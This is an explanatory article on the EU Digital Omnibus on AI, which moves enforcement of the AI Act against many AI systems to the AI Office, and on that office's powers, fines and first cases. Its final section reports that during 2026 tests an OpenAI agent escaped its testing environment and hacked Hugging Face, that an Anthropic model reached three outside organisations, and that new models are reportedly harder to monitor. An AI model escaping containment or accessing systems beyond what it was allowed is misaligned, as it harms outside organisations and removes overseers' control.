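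A model is not yet a product. The chatbot or hiring tool that runs on it is an AI system, with rules of its own. The 2024 Act already let the AI Office supervise a system if the same provider had developed the model, but it left open whether national authorities could act too, and it set out no procedure for fines. The Digital Omnibus on AI settled both points. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, lists this amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, with a publication date of 24 July 2026 in the Official Journal. The final text, which the Council of the European Union (2026) has put online, makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of systems:

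- systems that run on a general-purpose AI model, if the same provider or companies in the same corporate group developed both the model and the system
- systems that are, or form part of, one of the very large online platforms or search engines that the Commission already supervises under the Digital Services Act

Four kinds of system in the first group remain with national authorities:

1. systems related to products under the EU safety laws in the Act's Annex I, such as medical devices and toys
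2. systems for critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water or electricity
3. systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide themselves, within limits set by Article 74(6)
4. systems for the administration of justice

These exceptions do not apply to the second group. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the AI Office's exclusive competence took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as its power to fine model providers.

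The competence covers the providers of these systems. It covers a deployer, such as an employer using a hiring tool, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. National authorities supervise all other deployers. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

In the 2022 draft report, the Commission's right to step in depended mainly on how far the harm had spread. Today the spread doesn't matter. The AI Office is responsible for the case if a model company's chatbot breaks the Act in Belgium alone, but it can act on an independent developer's product that breaks the Act in 27 countries only if the product is part of a very large platform or search engine.

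### From suspicion to a fine

Articles 75a to 75d set out how the AI Office deals with the systems it supervises. It has all the powers of a market surveillance authority and can open an investigation when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. It can also use its powers before opening an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes an online complaint tool for individuals and organisations.

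The AI Office can ask a company for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. The company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined if its answer is incorrect or misleading. It must answer a formal decision, which it can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice. The AI Office can also order a company to explain its system, give access to it and keep relevant data.

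Inspections can be remote or on site. Inspectors can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, but only in the EU. They can inspect an American company's offices in Dublin but not its laboratories in California. If national law requires a court's permission for an inspection, the AI Office must apply for it. The judge checks that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's file. If the company resists, the national authority must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary.

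A company under investigation can offer commitments. If the AI Office finds them sufficient, it can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case if the company breaks them, the facts change materially or the company's information was incomplete or wrong. If it accepts no commitments, the AI Office sends the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It can then formally find the company non-compliant, order it to comply within a reasonable period and fine it. Before banning or restricting a system in a country, the AI Office must notify that country's market surveillance authority.

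The maximum fines are the same as those national authorities can impose. The highest, for prohibited practices, is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The AI Office can also charge a company that broke the rules for the full cost of the investigation.

Daily penalties can put pressure on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a formal request for information or fails to carry out a decision. The daily limit is 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover". The wording is clumsy, but the sensible reading is 5% of one day's turnover, or about €1.4 million for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

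The AI Office has five years to act, counted from the infringement or, if the infringement continues, from the day it ends. Implementing rules will specify what interrupts this period. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a draft from October 2026, six investigative steps would each restart the period, up to a total of ten years. To let a company see the evidence against it, Article 75d provides for access to the file through "negotiated disclosure", but excludes internal documents and the AI Office's correspondence with national authorities. Under the draft, only the company's outside advisers could see the file, not its own staff.

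### How a national authority can ask for action

Under Article 75(2a), a national authority that suspects a breach by a provider the AI Office supervises can ask the AI Office to assess the matter. The request must name the company, describe the facts and explain the suspicion. It must go through the country's single point of contact, the authority each member state must designate to deal with the public and other authorities under the Act. Within four months, the AI Office must say whether it intends to use its powers and, if not, why. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome.

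Article 75a(2) gives national authorities a second, looser version of the same right. An authority can send the AI Office a request whenever it has reason to suspect a breach, and the paragraph mentions neither the contact point nor a deadline. An authority in a country without a contact point could presumably use this version, but it could not insist on a reply within four months.

The present procedure resembles the 2022 chapter at several steps.

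| Step | 2022 chapter (Articles 68a to 68i) | Rules since August 2026 (Articles 75 to 75d) |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a case to the Commission | Widespread infringement, risk to 45 million people, or inaction in two member states | One provider or group developed both model and system, or the system is part of a very large platform or search engine |
| National authorities | Handle the case until the Commission opens proceedings, then hand over their file | Cannot enforce against the provider, but can request action and must assist |
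| Can the Commission decline a case? | Yes | Yes, but it owes a requesting authority reasons within four months |
| Requests for information | At most 15 days to answer | The AI Office sets the deadline; a simple request needs no answer |
| Inspections | Written authorisation, no mention of a court | Court authorisation where national law requires it |
| Before a decision | Preliminary findings | Preliminary findings; the company can offer binding commitments |
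| Main fines | High-risk systems only | Any applicable provision, including the bans |
| Time limit | In a recital only | Five years |

The 2022 and 2026 texts both borrow from the Digital Services Act and the Market Surveillance Regulation. That is enough to explain their similarities, so the similarities do not show that the 2026 drafters worked from the 2022 text.

### The hiring tool under today's rules

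Suppose first that the Portuguese company is independent and builds its hiring tool on a model that it licenses from a large AI company. The AI Office supervises the model, but national authorities supervise the tool because a different company developed it. If the tool discriminates against older applicants in Belgium and Spain, those countries' authorities can use the ordinary procedure for national measures or agree on a joint investigation. If they need information about the model and cannot get it, Article 75(3) lets them ask the AI Office, which must respond within 30 days. If the authorities do nothing, the AI Office cannot take over the case.

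The independent company's tool could come under the AI Office in one way. If a networking site that counts as a very large online platform built the tool into its service, the AI Office would become the only supervisor of the tool's provider.

If the company behind the model also sells the hiring tool, only the AI Office can investigate and fine the company, even if every rejected applicant lives in Belgium. The Belgian authority can send the Office a request and may wait up to four months for an answer. But it still supervises the Belgian employers that use the tool, so a single complaint may lead to two cases. If the bias comes from the training data, the provider is probably at fault. If an employer ignored the instructions or fed the tool unsuitable data, the case belongs to the Belgian authority. Often the cause will be unclear until someone has investigated.

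A business decision can also change who supervises the tool, even if the tool looks the same to applicants. If the model company bought the Portuguese developer, the AI Office would take over supervision. If the developer then rebuilt the tool on a rival's model, the national authorities would supervise it again.

For now, neither the AI Office nor a national authority could enforce the Act's main requirements for such tools, including those on data quality. The Omnibus postponed these requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 111(2) also exempts tools already on the market by the later date unless their design changes significantly, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using an old, biased hiring tool, subject only to other laws such as those against discrimination.

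### The dispute over centralisation

When the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, it argued that a stronger AI Office would make enforcement more coherent. The Commission already had sole responsibility for general-purpose models, and an office that has examined a model is well placed to judge the products that the same company builds on it. Otherwise, up to 27 countries could investigate the same chatbot, each with fewer specialists than the AI Office.

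Bertuzzi reported that Italy, Germany and other governments wanted to limit the AI Office's role because they feared for their national regulators. The whole package was contentious in the Council. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) collects written comments on the second compromise text from 21 governments, including Germany and Italy. The best argument for limiting the Office's role was the expertise of existing national regulators.

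The four exceptions partly answer this objection. Under Recital 31, national authorities should keep responsibility particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. The AI Office can also ask national authorities to investigate on its behalf, or borrow their experts if they agree. But the exceptions do not cover employment or education. A country that has put its labour inspectorate in charge of hiring systems must leave a model company's hiring tool to the AI Office, however well the inspectorate knows the subject.

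The data protection authorities gave the plan conditional support. Other critics doubted that the Commission was independent enough for the job, since it also makes trade policy, promotes European industry and negotiates with foreign governments. The concern is plausible. In November 2026, while the AI Office was questioning two American companies, the EU was renewing its push for a global AI agreement that needed US support, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

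As safeguards, the law requires the AI Office to publish its decisions on commitments and non-compliance, and allows the Court of Justice to cancel, reduce or increase the Office's fines. These work well against excessive enforcement but much less well against inaction. If political pressure kept the Office from opening a case, there would be no decision to publish and no fine to review. A national authority that had asked the Office to act would at least receive reasons, but it could not take over the case.

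Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote doesn't reliably show support for centralised enforcement, because the same law also delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems and banned AI "nudification" apps.

### Staff and contact points

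The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget process. The think tank Pour Demain found the projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

The member states were also slow to set up their national authorities. In March 2026, only eight of the 27 had a listed single point of contact, although the deadline for designating one was August 2025. The lawmakers gave this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. When enforcement began, the Commission reminded governments that enforcement would depend on properly designated and well-resourced authorities. National authorities matter most for independent developers, whose products the AI Office usually cannot supervise.

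Member states have begun to share their experience with market surveillance and prohibited practices, which they discussed at the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026. Uuk's account of the meeting does not mention a joint investigation.

### The first cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most advanced models, had to answer extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that these "simple requests" were more demanding than the name suggests. Until then, Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative.

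The most prominent cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe had stayed silent about the first intrusion. Both companies later handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews, that the AI Office considered these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

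In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that month, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, with measures ranging from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also warned that the strictest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves, which the EU has little capacity to check.

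By 6 December 2026 the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers incidents during testing, but Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly. Either way, the cases are about models and fall under Article 88, so they will not test the AI Office's new powers over AI systems.
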